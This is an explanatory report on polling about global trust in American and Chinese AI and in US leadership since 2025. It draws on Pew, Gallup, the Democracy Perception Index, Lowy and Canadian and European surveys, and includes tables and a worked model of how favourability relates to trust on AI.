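Most people who told Public First that they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to The Next Web. If this holds for the 19% of non-Americans who distrusted American models, at least about one in ten non-American respondents used AI that they said they didn't trust. These people may find the American products better, be given them at work, or know of no good alternative.

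Lower prices probably draw some users to Chinese models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported that a new model from Zhipu, a Beijing company, cost roughly a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. A small software firm in Nigeria might choose it for that reason alone, without any warmth towards China. In China, availability also matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues note that many educated Chinese use virtual private networks and other workarounds to reach foreign models, even though they trust them less than DeepSeek.

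Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless found that trust in two American brands, ChatGPT and Gemini, rose over the year in nearly every market it tracked. Net trust in AI averaged about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia, and distrust was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. In the United States, net trust fell for seven of the ten leading AI brands.

That pattern suggests another reason to be cautious about the Public First scores. Canadians or Britons who distrust American models may dislike AI in general. Comparing American with Chinese models helps, because a general dislike should lower both scores, and the 24-point American lead is too large to come from that alone. But people may also answer differently about ChatGPT, which they know from daily use, than about "American models", a phrase that brings the country to mind.

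None of these surveys separates trust from price and availability as reasons for using a model. An experiment could do so by asking people to choose between models that vary randomly in nationality, price and quality, then estimating how much more they would pay for an American one. If a modest discount would make most people switch, American companies could lose many of their foreign users even if those users trusted the United States as much as before.

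## How has confidence in US leadership changed since 2025?

Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, opinion of the United States has worsened in most countries surveyed, and the largest surveys now rate China higher. Opinion also fell under George W. Bush and during Trump's first term, but recovered in most allied countries within months of a new president taking office, so at least a partial recovery seems likely. Some signs suggest the damage may last longer this time, but they vary by country, and no survey can settle the question while Trump is still president.

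### China overtakes the United States

Pew interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026 (Wike, Silver and colleagues, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, 2026). In the median country, 37% had a favourable opinion of the United States and 57% an unfavourable one. Favourable opinion fell between 2025 and 2026 in 15 of the 24 countries where Pew asked in both years. It rose only in Mexico, from 29% to 40%.

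China's rating was higher than the American one in 27 of the 36 countries, though in a few of them the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, found the United States clearly ahead in only six: Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland. China's lead is new. These are the medians for the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023:

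| Median of 20 countries | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the US | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Favourable to China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the US president | 54% (Biden) | 47% (Biden) | 32% (Trump) | 21% (Trump) |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

Confidence in US leadership was already falling under Biden, but it fell more between 2025 and 2026 than in the two previous falls combined. Pew's 2025 interviews covered only the start of Trump's term.

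More people now have confidence in Xi than in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, but most have confidence in neither. Across all 36 countries, a median of 34% had confidence in Xi, 31% in Russian President Vladimir Putin, and 23% in Trump.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Canadians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 57% to 33%, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 14% to 44%. China's 30-point gain was larger than the United States' 24-point loss. Most of the US decline came between 2024 and 2025, when favourable views fell from 54% to 34%. Opinion of the United States then barely moved, while opinion of China kept improving. Anger at Washington may have made China look better by comparison, but Pew's figures aren't enough to tell whether it did.

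The United States does better when countries are weighted by population, as for trust on AI. Across the 24 countries surveyed in both years, the share of people favourable to it fell from 51% to 42%, still slightly above China's 38% in 2026. Without India, China would lead by 50% to 39%. Pew also surveyed Pakistan and Bangladesh in 2026, which have roughly 140 million and 115 million adults. Adding just those two would put China ahead by 42% to 40%, even with India included. The two countries are therefore close on this measure, and which one leads depends on which populous countries are in the survey.

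The timing of the 2026 survey probably lowered the United States' ratings. In every country, Pew did most or all of its interviews after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. A median of 74% disapproved of how Trump was dealing with Iran. Wike and colleagues also report a statistical analysis suggesting that opinion of the United States worsened in some countries as the war went on. Some of the lost confidence could therefore return as the war subsides.

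### How people think each country uses its power

People can like a country without wanting it to have power over them. Several of Pew's questions come closer to that issue, although none of them mentions AI. In 17 middle-income countries, Pew asked about both the United States and China:

| Median of 17 middle-income countries | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Interferes in other countries' affairs | 75% | 45% |
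| Is a reliable partner | 49% | 69% |
| Contributes to peace and stability | 40% | 58% |
| Takes the interests of countries like theirs into account | 42% | 57% |

China does better on all four. Its advantage might be smaller in high-income countries, where Pew did not ask these questions about China.

The interference figure is the hardest to interpret, though it looks the most damaging for an American claim to lead. In the Philippines, 75% said the United States interferes in other countries, yet 81% called it a reliable partner and 74% said it takes the interests of countries like theirs into account. Kenyans and Nigerians gave a similar mix of answers. Americans were more likely than people in any of the 17 countries to say the United States interferes, at 83%. Many people evidently see interference as something a superpower does, and some may welcome it when it helps their side. The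 belief also isn't new in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, where the share who hold it had not changed significantly since 2023.

The share of people who call the United States a reliable partner has fallen sharply in some countries. Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026) reported that a median of 47% across the 36 countries called it reliable and 50% did not. In Canada, the share fell from 83% in 2022 to 35% in 2026. It fell by 52 points in Sweden, 47 in the Netherlands and 44 in Germany.

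These falls are so large partly because opinion of the United States was unusually high in 2022, when it was leading the Western response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Pew also asked the question in 2021, when 68% of Canadians called the United States reliable. Measured from that year, the Canadian fall is 33 points instead of 48. The baseline matters even more in South Korea, where the share calling the United States reliable rose from 58% in 2021 to 83% in 2022, then fell to 57% in 2026, almost the same as in 2021.

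A country could be reliable and still write all the rules for its own benefit. Pew asks separately whether the United States considers the interests of countries like the respondent's when making international policy. Of these questions, this one probably comes closest to measuring whether people abroad would expect fair treatment from an American government with much more power. In 2026, a median of 32% said the United States does, compared with 10% in France and 8% in Sweden.

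Even in better years, only a minority of people in some allied countries thought the United States considered their interests. Pew has asked Canadians about this ten times since 2002, and the highest share who agreed was 37%, in 2023. In France the highest was 35%, and in Spain 22%. German opinion has varied more, with 60% agreeing in 2023 and 23% in 2026. If opinion returned to the levels of the Biden years, most Germans would again agree, but most Canadians, French and Spaniards still would not.

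Pew also asks whether the US and Chinese governments respect the personal freedoms of their own people. The share of Swedes who said the US government does fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026. The share also fell by at least 25 points in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain. Few people in these countries rate China higher. In Sweden, 6% said the Chinese government respects its people's freedoms, and the medians across all 36 countries were 39% for the United States and 26% for China. China rated higher than the United States in some countries, including Mexico, where the figures were 35% and 20%.

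Foreigners cannot vote in the United States, and American courts and elections are among the few things that might restrain a president on their behalf. Someone who thinks those restraints are failing Americans has little reason to think they would protect foreigners. Still, a government's treatment of its own citizens is only indirect evidence of how it would treat people in other countries.

### Where the United States is still ahead

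In five of the six countries where people clearly prefer the United States to China, opinion of the United States has also fallen since 2024. It has risen in the sixth, Israel.

| Country | Favourable to US, 2024 | Favourable to US, 2026 | Favourable to China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 77% | 81% | 19% |
| Philippines | 74% | 56% | 40% |
| Japan | 70% | 50% | 11% |
| Poland | 77% | 49% | 39% |
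| India | 51% | 45% | 23% |
| South Korea | 77% | 45% | 28% |

The United States outpolls China in Japan more because people dislike China than because they are enthusiastic about the United States. Japanese people were evenly split between favourable and unfavourable views of the United States, while just 7% had confidence in Xi. India, Japan and the Philippines all have territorial disputes with China, which probably makes American power look less threatening to them than Chinese power. That could help the United States if people had to choose between an American and a Chinese AGI, but it would help much less if they could also choose an international project or one of their own.

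The Philippines is the clearest case of positive support. Besides calling the United States reliable, Filipinos had more confidence in Trump than people in any of the other 35 countries, at 68%. Yet 50% also had confidence in Xi, and 61% in the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Filipinos seem to rate foreign leaders generously, much as Nigerians and Kenyans rated foreign AI regulators.

National figures don't show how sharply opinion can differ between groups within a country. In Israel, 96% of Jews and 19% of Arabs had a favourable opinion of the United States. Nigeria's overall figure was 63%, but the share among Muslims had fallen from 73% to 36% in a year, while 82% of Christians remained favourable. A government in either country could back American leadership with majority support and still face a large minority strongly opposed to it.

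Opinion in Hungary moved the other way on several questions. The share of Hungarians who said the United States considers their interests rose from 15% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, and the share who called it a reliable partner rose six points from 2022. Pew switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews in Hungary between these surveys, which may explain some of the rise.

### Do other polls agree?

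Opinion of the United States has also fallen in every other major survey series, though the series differ on how far it has fallen and on whether opinion of China has improved.

| Survey | What it measures | US, 2024 | US, latest | China, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 20 countries | Favourable opinion | 54% | 36% (2026) | 46% |
| Gallup, over 130 countries | Approval of the country's leadership | 39% | 31% (2025) | 36% |
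| Democracy Perception Index, about 100 countries | Positive minus negative views | +22 | −16 (2026) | +7 |
| Lowy Institute, Australia only | Trust to act responsibly in the world | 56% | 31% (2026) | 28% |

Gallup, an American polling company, has polled on the most presidents. Ray, Vigers and Ritter report in *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* that approval of US leadership fell by ten points or more in 44 countries between 2024 and 2025, and rose by a similar amount in only seven. The largest fall was 39 points, in Germany. In NATO countries approval fell by 14 points to 21%, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval*. Gallup did all of these interviews before the war with Iran, so the war can't be the main cause of the decline.

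Gallup and the Democracy Perception Index both put China ahead of the United States in 2025, a year before Pew did. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, therefore treated Pew's 2026 result as confirmation of a known trend. Gallup and Pew differed at least partly because Gallup interviewed people throughout 2025, while Pew finished in April. They also surveyed different countries. Pew's 20 include eight in Europe and only three in Africa, while Gallup's 130 include many smaller and poorer countries.

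The Democracy Perception Index is an annual survey for the Alliance of Democracies, a Danish foundation. The US score fell from +22 in 2024 to −5 in 2025 (Alliance of Democracies, *Democracy Perception Index*) and to −16 in 2026 (Free Malaysia Today, *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump*, 2026). The 2026 survey covered about 94,000 people in 98 countries (Aris, *Global democracy perception of US collapses*, 2026).

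The index's 38-point fall is consistent with Pew's 18-point fall over the same two years because the index is a net score. Each person who switches from a positive to a negative view lowers it twice, by reducing the positive share and raising the negative share. If the 18% of people in Pew's typical country who stopped viewing the United States positively had all come to view it negatively, its net score there would have fallen by 36 points.

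The two surveys do disagree about China. Its score on the index fell from +14 in 2025 to +7 in 2026, while Pew found that it gained eight points over roughly the same period. Differences in the countries surveyed or in the question wording might explain this, but the published results don't show which. The evidence that opinion of the US has fallen is therefore stronger than the evidence that opinion of China has risen.

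Respondents to the index's survey also said which country they think poses the greatest threat to the world. The United States came third, after Russia and Israel, but Calero (2026) notes that the survey's criteria were not explained. People could have been thinking of military attack, trade or damage to democracy, so the ranking is hard to use as evidence about any particular kind of American power.

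The United States has lost most of its lead over China in Australians' trust. When the Lowy Institute asked Australians which country they trust to act responsibly in the world, the United States led by 53 points in 2022. Lowy Institute (2026) put the lead at three points, 31% to 28%. Which country is now ahead is less clear, because it depends on the question. Pew found Australians more favourable to China than to the United States, by 31% to 24%. Both results are close, and Australians may like China a little more without trusting it more.

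### Sinking comfort with both powers

People who lose confidence in US leadership don't necessarily want China to lead instead. A survey for the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, questioned more than 35,000 people in 34 countries in July and August 2026. *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions* (Shalal, 2026) reports that they had become less comfortable with either country leading, while trust in international institutions had risen. Many regarded both powers as threats. *全球34國民調* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, adds that 57% wanted countries to cooperate on global problems even if that meant compromising some national interests, up from 55% a year earlier, though that rise is too small to mean much.

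This fits Pew's results better than it first seems, because people can view China favourably without wanting it to lead the world. Someone in Jakarta, for example, may just admire Chinese trains and phones and resent American tariffs. Gallup found the same wariness across countries. In 45% of the countries it surveyed in 2025, more people disapproved than approved of American leadership, and the same was true of Chinese leadership. Only 5% of countries leaned strongly towards the United States and 8% towards China.

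Ruberry (2026), in *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*, quotes the survey's commissioner as saying that people facing global problems "are no longer asking what do the Americans think". This interpretation, from the organisation that paid for the survey, goes further than the reported figures. People can be less comfortable with American leadership without being indifferent to it, particularly in AI, where American companies are ahead.

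### One president or the country?

A new president could restore much of the lost goodwill if people object mainly to Trump, but might not if they have changed their minds about the United States. Pew's figures show US favourability falling twice before, around the Iraq war and during Trump's first term. Pew's next surveys after Barack Obama took office in January 2009 and Joe Biden in January 2021 were in the spring of those years.

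| Favourable to the US | 2002 | 2008 | 2009 | 2016 | Summer 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 63% | 42% | 74% | 64% | 31% | 65% | 46% | 27% |
| Germany | 61% | 31% | 64% | 56% | 26% | 59% | 49% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 75% | 53% | 69% | 61% | 41% | 64% | 54% | 41% |
| Japan | 72% | 50% | 60% | 71% | 42% | 71% | 70% | 50% |
| Turkey | 30% | 12% | 15% | – | – | – | 18% | 13% |

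In Germany, favourable opinion of the United States rose by 33 points after Obama took office and by 33 points again after Biden did. Both had done little by the time of those spring surveys, so people were mostly responding to who was in office. In France, some people seem to have responded even before Biden took office, as favourable opinion rose from 31% in the summer of 2020 to 50% in the autumn, around the time of his election. Current opinion in France, Germany and the UK is about where it was in the summer of 2020, before that recovery.

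Answers to the more demanding questions also recovered. The share of Germans who said the United States considers their interests rose from 27% in 2007 to 54% in 2009, fell to 19% in 2018, and reached 60% in 2023. In Spain, the share who said the US government respects its people's freedoms was 31% in 2018, 60% in 2021 and 33% in 2026. Sweden's fall from 61% to 27% on that question looks less exceptional given that its share was 36% in 2018. Faith in American institutions seemed to fall during Trump's first term and, at least in what people told pollsters, recovered after he left.

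Gallup's polling shows a similar pattern. Median approval of US leadership was 31% in 2025, within its earlier range of 30%, in the first and last years of Trump's first term, to 49% in 2009. China had also overtaken the United States twice before, once under Bush and once under Trump, and lost its lead both times. But disapproval of US leadership reached a record 48% in 2025, and net approval was −15, slightly below the previous low of −13 in 2020.

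Favourable opinion of the United States doesn't always recover after it falls. In Turkey, it fell from 30% in 2002 to 9% in 2007, and Obama's election raised it only to 15%. It has never been above 30% since. Turks may have been reacting to American policy in their region, which didn't change much when Obama took office.

The recovery under Biden was also weaker than the one under Obama. In France, favourable opinion was 74% in Obama's first year and 64% in his last. Under Biden it fell from 65% to 46% in three years. By 2024, before Trump's return, much of the goodwill that came with Biden had faded in France and some had faded in Germany and the UK, but it held up in Japan.

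Comparing Trump's two terms is a more direct test. If opinion of the United States simply followed opinion of its president, countries with about the same confidence in Trump as in 2020 would now view the United States about as favourably as they did then.

| Country | Confidence in Trump, 2020 | Confidence in Trump, 2026 | Favourable to US, 2020 | Favourable to US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 17% | 22% | 59% | 45% |
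| Italy | 16% | 17% | 45% | 31% |
| Spain | 17% | 21% | 40% | 30% |
| Germany | 10% | 16% | 26% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 19% | 26% | 41% | 41% |
| Japan | 25% | 25% | 42% | 50% |

South Koreans, Italians and Spaniards think no worse of Trump than they did in 2020, but considerably worse of the United States. Many people abroad also thought in 2020 that the United States was handling the coronavirus badly, so that year is a low baseline. In these three countries, something beyond dislike of the president seems to have damaged the country's reputation, possibly the tariffs, the Iran war, or Trump's election to a second term. Germany and the UK show no such damage, and Japan shows the opposite.

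The evidence of a change is stronger in Australia. In the Lowy Institute's *Trust in the United States* (2026), the share of Australians who trusted the United States to act responsibly rose from 60% in 2006, under Bush, to 82% in 2009. It never fell below 51% during Trump's first term, but was 36% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. Lowy changed its survey method during the series, which could explain a few percentage points, but hardly the 20-point gap between the lowest results of Trump's two terms.

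Australians trust the United States more than they trust its president. In Lowy Institute's *Trust in global powers* (2026), 21% had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, ten points fewer than trusted the United States. In 2025, after most of the fall in trust, 80% still called the alliance important for Australia's security, Asia Times reported. That suggests people can still value a military alliance when their trust in the ally collapses, perhaps because they see no substitute for it. By 2026, though, 51% said Australia's relationship with China was more important than its relationship with the United States, up eight points in a year and the first majority in the poll's history, according to The Star's *Australians lean toward China as trust in US dips* (2026).

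The next recovery in confidence may also be weaker, for a reason no poll has yet measured. In 2021, people abroad could regard Trump's first term as an aberration. After a second term, they know that American voters may choose a similar president again, so a successor they like would reassure them less about the president after that. This should matter most for long commitments. A Canadian might welcome a new president and still not want Canada to rely on American promises that must last twenty years.

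The reliability question is the best existing test of this argument. If Canadians, Germans and Swedes rate the next president highly but still call the United States an unreliable partner, they will be judging the country separately from its president, and less favourably. Pew has asked about reliability only since 2021, so it has no data on how the answers change when an unpopular president leaves office. The next scheduled change of president is in January 2029, and if a US-controlled AGI is built before then, opinion will be close to what it is now, even if it later proves temporary.

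## Does a worse opinion of the United States lower trust in it on AI?

A worse opinion of the United States probably lowers trust in it on AI, though nobody has measured by how much. In all 24 foreign countries Pew surveyed in 2025, people who liked the United States were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. But political identity and a general willingness to trust regulators also seem to influence these answers, so some of the link may not be causal. No published experiment appears to have changed people's opinion of the United States and then measured their trust in it on AI, and no published panel study appears to have tracked the two over time.

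### Who trusts the United States on AI

In Turkey, Poushter and colleagues found that 57% of people with a favourable opinion of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable one. Trust in other regulators follows the same pattern. In Poland, 61% of people who liked the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those who didn't.

People on the political right were more trusting of the United States than people on the left in 14 foreign countries, and less trusting in Turkey. These are some of the results:

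| Trust the US on AI | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15% | 30% | 53% |
| Canada | 21% | 31% | 47% |
| Spain | 21% | 31% | 45% |
| Brazil | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Germany | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Israel | 64% | 66% | 77% |
| Turkey | 30% | 29% | 16% |

Of the 15 foreign countries with a clear gap, Australia and Israel were the only ones where most people on the right trusted the United States. Pew did not ask about ideology in India, Indonesia or Kenya, three of the more trusting countries, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds there.

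Supporters of right-wing populist parties were also more trusting in all of the ten European countries except Sweden. They tend to like the United States more in general. According to Pew Research Center's *U.S. Image Declines in Many Nations Amid Low Confidence in Trump*, 63% of supporters of Alternative for Germany had a favourable opinion of the United States, compared with 25% of other Germans.

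In ten countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust the United States on AI. In Nigeria, 82% of the younger group did, compared with 65% of the older group. In most countries, younger adults also liked the United States more and were more excited about AI, so age may have little effect of its own. In 19 countries, younger adults were more trusting of China than older adults were.

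People who are mainly excited about AI are more likely to trust every regulator than people who are mainly concerned about it. In Brazil, 58% of the excited group trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 30% of the concerned group. In Mexico, trust in China was 56% and 32% in the same two groups. But only 10% of Brazilians were mainly excited, so their views have little effect on the national figure.

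### A worked example

A country's trust in the United States on AI is an average of two groups, weighted by their size:

total trust = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

Here *f* is the share of people with a favourable opinion of the United States, *a* is the share of them who trust it on AI, and *b* is the share of everyone else who do. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) found that 25% of Turks had a favourable opinion, and that 57% of them trusted the United States on AI, compared with 12% of other Turks. The formula gives 0.25 × 57 + 0.75 × 12, or about 23%, which matches the national figure Pew published.

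If favourability in Turkey fell by ten points and *a* and *b* stayed the same, total trust would fall by 4.5 points, to about 19% (0.15 × 57 + 0.85 × 12). In general, the change in trust is the change in *f* multiplied by the gap between *a* and *b*, which is 45 points in Turkey.

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because *a* and *b* would probably change. The first Turks to stop liking the United States might be people who had only mildly liked it and already had doubts about it on AI. If 35% of them trusted it on AI before they changed their minds and 30% did afterwards, total trust would fall by only half a point. Trust among those who still liked the United States would rise to about 72%, because the doubters had left that group.

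Trust could also fall by much more than 4.5 points. If Washington suddenly cut Turkey off from American AI, even people who still liked the United States might trust it less. If *a* fell to 47% and *b* to 8%, total trust would be about 14%, a fall of more than nine points. The same ten-point drop in favourability could therefore accompany almost no change in trust on AI or a large one, depending on who changed their minds and why.

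### Three explanations

When asked whether they trust the United States on AI, people who know little about AI regulation may give their general opinion of the country. If so, tariffs or a war would reduce trust in the United States on AI even if its AI policy stayed the same, and a popular new president would restore it.

People may instead be judging American AI policy and American companies. If so, a strict new AI law would raise trust even under an unpopular president, tariffs would make little difference, and people who had never heard of AI would mostly answer "not sure".

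Political identity could also shape both people's opinion of the United States and their trust in it on AI. A conservative Australian might like the United States and trust it on AI because its president is on the right, without either opinion causing the other. In that case, people on the left and right who liked the United States equally would still differ in how much they trusted it on AI, and if a Democrat became president, trust might rise on the left and fall on the right.

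Many Indians rated the United States as a regulator of AI without having said they had heard of AI, which is evidence against the idea that most people are judging AI policy. But people do distinguish between policy areas when they know something about them. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 36% had confidence in President Trump on immigration, and 21% on climate change. His general unpopularity would explain why both figures were low, but the 15-point difference suggests that people were also judging particular policies. As people learn more about American AI policy, their trust in the United States on AI could also come to depend more on that policy.

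Political identity is harder to separate from general opinion of the United States, because the left and right often disagree about the country. In Australia, 60% of people on the right had a favourable opinion of it, compared with 12% on the left. If liking the United States made as much difference to trust on AI in Australia as in Turkey, that 48-point gap would produce a gap in trust of about 22 points, but the actual gap was 38 points. Either opinion of the United States affects trust on AI far more in Australia than in Turkey, or ideology has an influence of its own.

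By the same calculation, differences in favourability account for the whole gap in trust between right and left in Israel. There, 97% of people on the right and 55% on the left had a favourable view of the United States, which would produce a gap in trust of about 19 points, compared with an actual gap of 13. Pew could settle the matter by publishing trust on AI by ideology separately for people who like and dislike the United States.

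### Countries that don't fit

Across the 24 countries, trust in the United States on AI rises with favourability (the correlation is about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). In countries where favourability was ten points higher, trust was about eight points higher on average. That is nearly twice the 4.5 points in the Turkish example, so countries with higher favourability probably also differ in other ways that raise trust.

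These eight countries were at least ten points away from the trust one would expect from their favourability:

| Country | Favourable to US | Expected trust on AI | Actual trust on AI | Average trust in EU and China on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 54% | 48% | 64% | 36% |
| Nigeria | 78% | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| Indonesia | 48% | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Italy | 47% | 42% | 32% | 38% |
| Argentina | 52% | 46% | 35% | 35% |
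| Poland | 55% | 49% | 37% | 29% |
| France | 36% | 33% | 21% | 32% |
| Brazil | 56% | 50% | 35% | 29% |

Brazilians liked the United States more than Indonesians did, but were 19 points less likely to trust it on AI. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that trust on AI just reflects general opinion of the United States.

Differences in trust in the EU and China, shown in the last column, explain much of this. That trust averaged 41% across all 24 countries. It was much higher in Nigeria and Indonesia, where people also trusted the United States more than expected, and below average in the five countries where people trusted the United States less than expected.

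Favourability alone accounts for about 72% of the variation across countries in trust in the United States on AI. Adding average trust in the EU and China raises this to about 85%. With only 24 countries these figures are rough, but they suggest that liking the United States and being willing to trust regulators are largely separate. A fall in favourability would not necessarily reduce people's willingness to trust regulators, so some trust in the United States on AI might remain.

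India doesn't fit this pattern, because Indians trusted the United States far more than they trusted the EU or China. India departs from the pattern partly because 27% of Indians gave no general opinion of the United States, which lowers the favourable share. If we leave out people who didn't answer and recalculate the line for all 24 countries, the gap between India's actual and expected trust shrinks from 16 points to about 8.

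Trust in the United States on AI was low in France, even for a country that didn't much like the United States. French people may well object to American technology companies, but their wariness isn't confined to American AI. Only 17% of them trusted China on AI, and fewer than half trusted the EU or France itself.

### Evidence on cause

The best before-and-after comparison for AI comes from the United States. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares surveys from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, a year into Trump's second term. It groups people who lean towards a party with that party's supporters.

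| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |

The parties moved in opposite directions, which suggests that opinion of the president affected trust on AI. Growing worry about AI alone would probably have moved both parties in the same direction. The figures for companies changed in the same way but by less, even though the companies had not changed hands. However, AI policy changed along with the president, and some Democrats may have disliked the new policy itself.

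Among all Americans, the share with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose only from 62% to 67%, because opposite shifts in the two parties largely cancelled out. Something similar could happen in a foreign country where the left loses trust in the United States and the right gains it.

Many people abroad divide over American presidents much as American partisans do. In 2025, 56% of Alternative for Germany's supporters had confidence in Trump, compared with 8% of people who viewed the party negatively. Right-wing Europeans' higher trust in the United States may therefore depend on who is president. Pew cannot check this with its 2025 AI survey, because interviews in every country except Indonesia began after Trump's inauguration.

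A new president can change what people expect from the United States on foreign policy. Pew Research Center's *Views of the U.S. have worsened while opinions of China have improved* (2025) reports that 63% of Germans had confidence in Biden to do the right thing in world affairs in 2024, and 18% had confidence in Trump a year later. Across the 24 countries, confidence in the president fell in 13 and rose in six. But the question names the president, so a change of president should affect its answers more than answers about whether "the United States" can regulate AI.

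Experiments provide stronger evidence of causation, but the available ones measure attitudes to technology, not trust in a foreign regulator. Cheng (2026) reports in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* that messages portraying foreign technology as a threat reduced people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. The researchers had not changed the system itself, so worry about another country's power can evidently make people view its AI less favourably.

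Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, ran a pilot with 199 Americans. They described a technology, randomly varied how advanced it was and what kind of country owned it, and asked whether the government should encourage or restrict its use. Foreign ownership lowered support by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. When the analysis included an interaction between friendliness and democracy, the effect of foreign ownership was smaller and could have been due to chance.

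The pilot is less clear on the more relevant question here, whether people prefer technology from friendly countries. Average support was about 0.3 points higher for technology from friendly countries than from competitors, but the regression estimate for friendliness pointed in the opposite direction. Zhang and Zu plan a full experiment with 2,200 people each in the United States and China, which could give a clearer answer.

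Interviews suggest that distrust of a government can become distrust of an AI product. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a graduate student in China said ChatGPT was powerful but wondered about the data: "Maybe it goes straight to the U.S. government." An office worker in Shanghai said she would not know whom to complain to if her data leaked to the United States. These worries about AI depend on what people think of the American government, so it may be hard to separate a user's opinion of the United States from their judgement of AI.

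Mexico will be an interesting test, because favourable opinion of the United States rose there by 11 points between 2025 and 2026 while falling in most other countries. If Mexico had Turkey's 45-point gap, that rise would increase trust in the United States on AI by about five points. This is only slightly more than the margin of error on the change between two polls, so Mexico alone wouldn't settle the question. If Pew asked again in all 24 countries and trust on AI had fallen most where favourability fell most, that would be much better evidence that a worse opinion of the United States lowers trust in it on AI.

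## Do allied publics want to depend on American AI?

Many people in allied countries want to rely less on American technology, but it is unclear how much they would give up to do so. Most polls are about technology in general, and few both name the United States and mention a downside to relying on it less. In one survey that did both, 85% of the German companies surveyed thought Germany was too dependent on American cloud providers, while nearly 40% would accept disadvantages to keep their data in Germany. Allies with a threatening neighbour tend to still have a better opinion of the United States, so fear may make dependence on it easier to accept.

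### Three reasons to want independence

Technological dependence means reliance on AI models, chips or computing services controlled from another country. Canadians who want less of it may distrust the United States, distrust any foreign supplier, or simply want the jobs and profits to stay in Canada. Suppose a Canadian hospital is buying an AI system to read scans. Each reason would lead to a different choice:

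| Reason | French system | Canadian system | American system run from Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the United States | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Distrust of any foreign supplier | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Support for Canadian industry | Second best | Preferred | Acceptable if it employs Canadians |

All three groups would say yes if a pollster asked whether Canada should build its own AI. To tell them apart, the pollster would have to ask the same question about several countries or ask people for their reasons. The difference matters because a more popular American president might win back people who distrust the United States but would do little to change the minds of people who want Canadian jobs.

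### Canada

*Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,803 adults conducted by the Angus Reid Institute, a non-profit Canadian pollster, from 7 to 11 May 2026. Asked which of two statements was closer to their view, 46% chose "We need domestic AI infrastructure to ensure digital services stay under Canadian control", 25% said this was not really a concern in a global technology economy, and 28% were not sure.

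The statements don't mention the United States or any cost. Given how far Canadian opinion of the United States has fallen, many respondents were probably thinking of American companies, but people worried about foreign control in general would have answered the same way.

Canadians who follow business news may feel more strongly. Butt (2026) reports a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, in which nearly 80% wanted Canada to prioritise AI sovereignty even if the United States retaliated on trade. They were split on whether foreign technology giants should take part. If half accepted foreign companies, at least roughly 30% must have wanted both sovereignty and foreign involvement, so sovereignty can't mean keeping American companies out for them. The subscribers don't represent the Canadian public, though, and probably know and care more about the subject than most Canadians.

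Canadians also want more independence in defence. In *Canada*, Chomsky describes a Pollara poll in which 82% said the country should defend itself without relying too heavily on other countries. An association of Canadian defence companies released the poll, and its members would profit from that policy.

### The United Kingdom, Germany and France

British polls show dislike of big technology companies more clearly than dislike of American ones. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) polled 2,342 UK adults, and 45% said enforcement of laws on Big Tech's influence and power was too relaxed. The share ranged from 63% among Green supporters to 35% among supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Some of them would object just as much to a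 British giant.

TechRadar's *Brits are turning their backs on US Big Tech* reports research by Proton, a Swiss privacy company, which found that 74% of Britons were concerned about Europe's reliance on American apps and services, and that 57% would switch to European alternatives when possible. Most European suppliers are also foreign to Britons, so neither a wish to buy British nor a distrust of all foreigners explains these results well. But Proton sells such alternatives, and "when possible" lets people agree without considering price or quality.

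Other British evidence is less specific to the United States. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that concern about technological sovereignty is starting to reach the public, and points to growing calls to curb foreign ownership of infrastructure. Such curbs would also affect French or Chinese owners.

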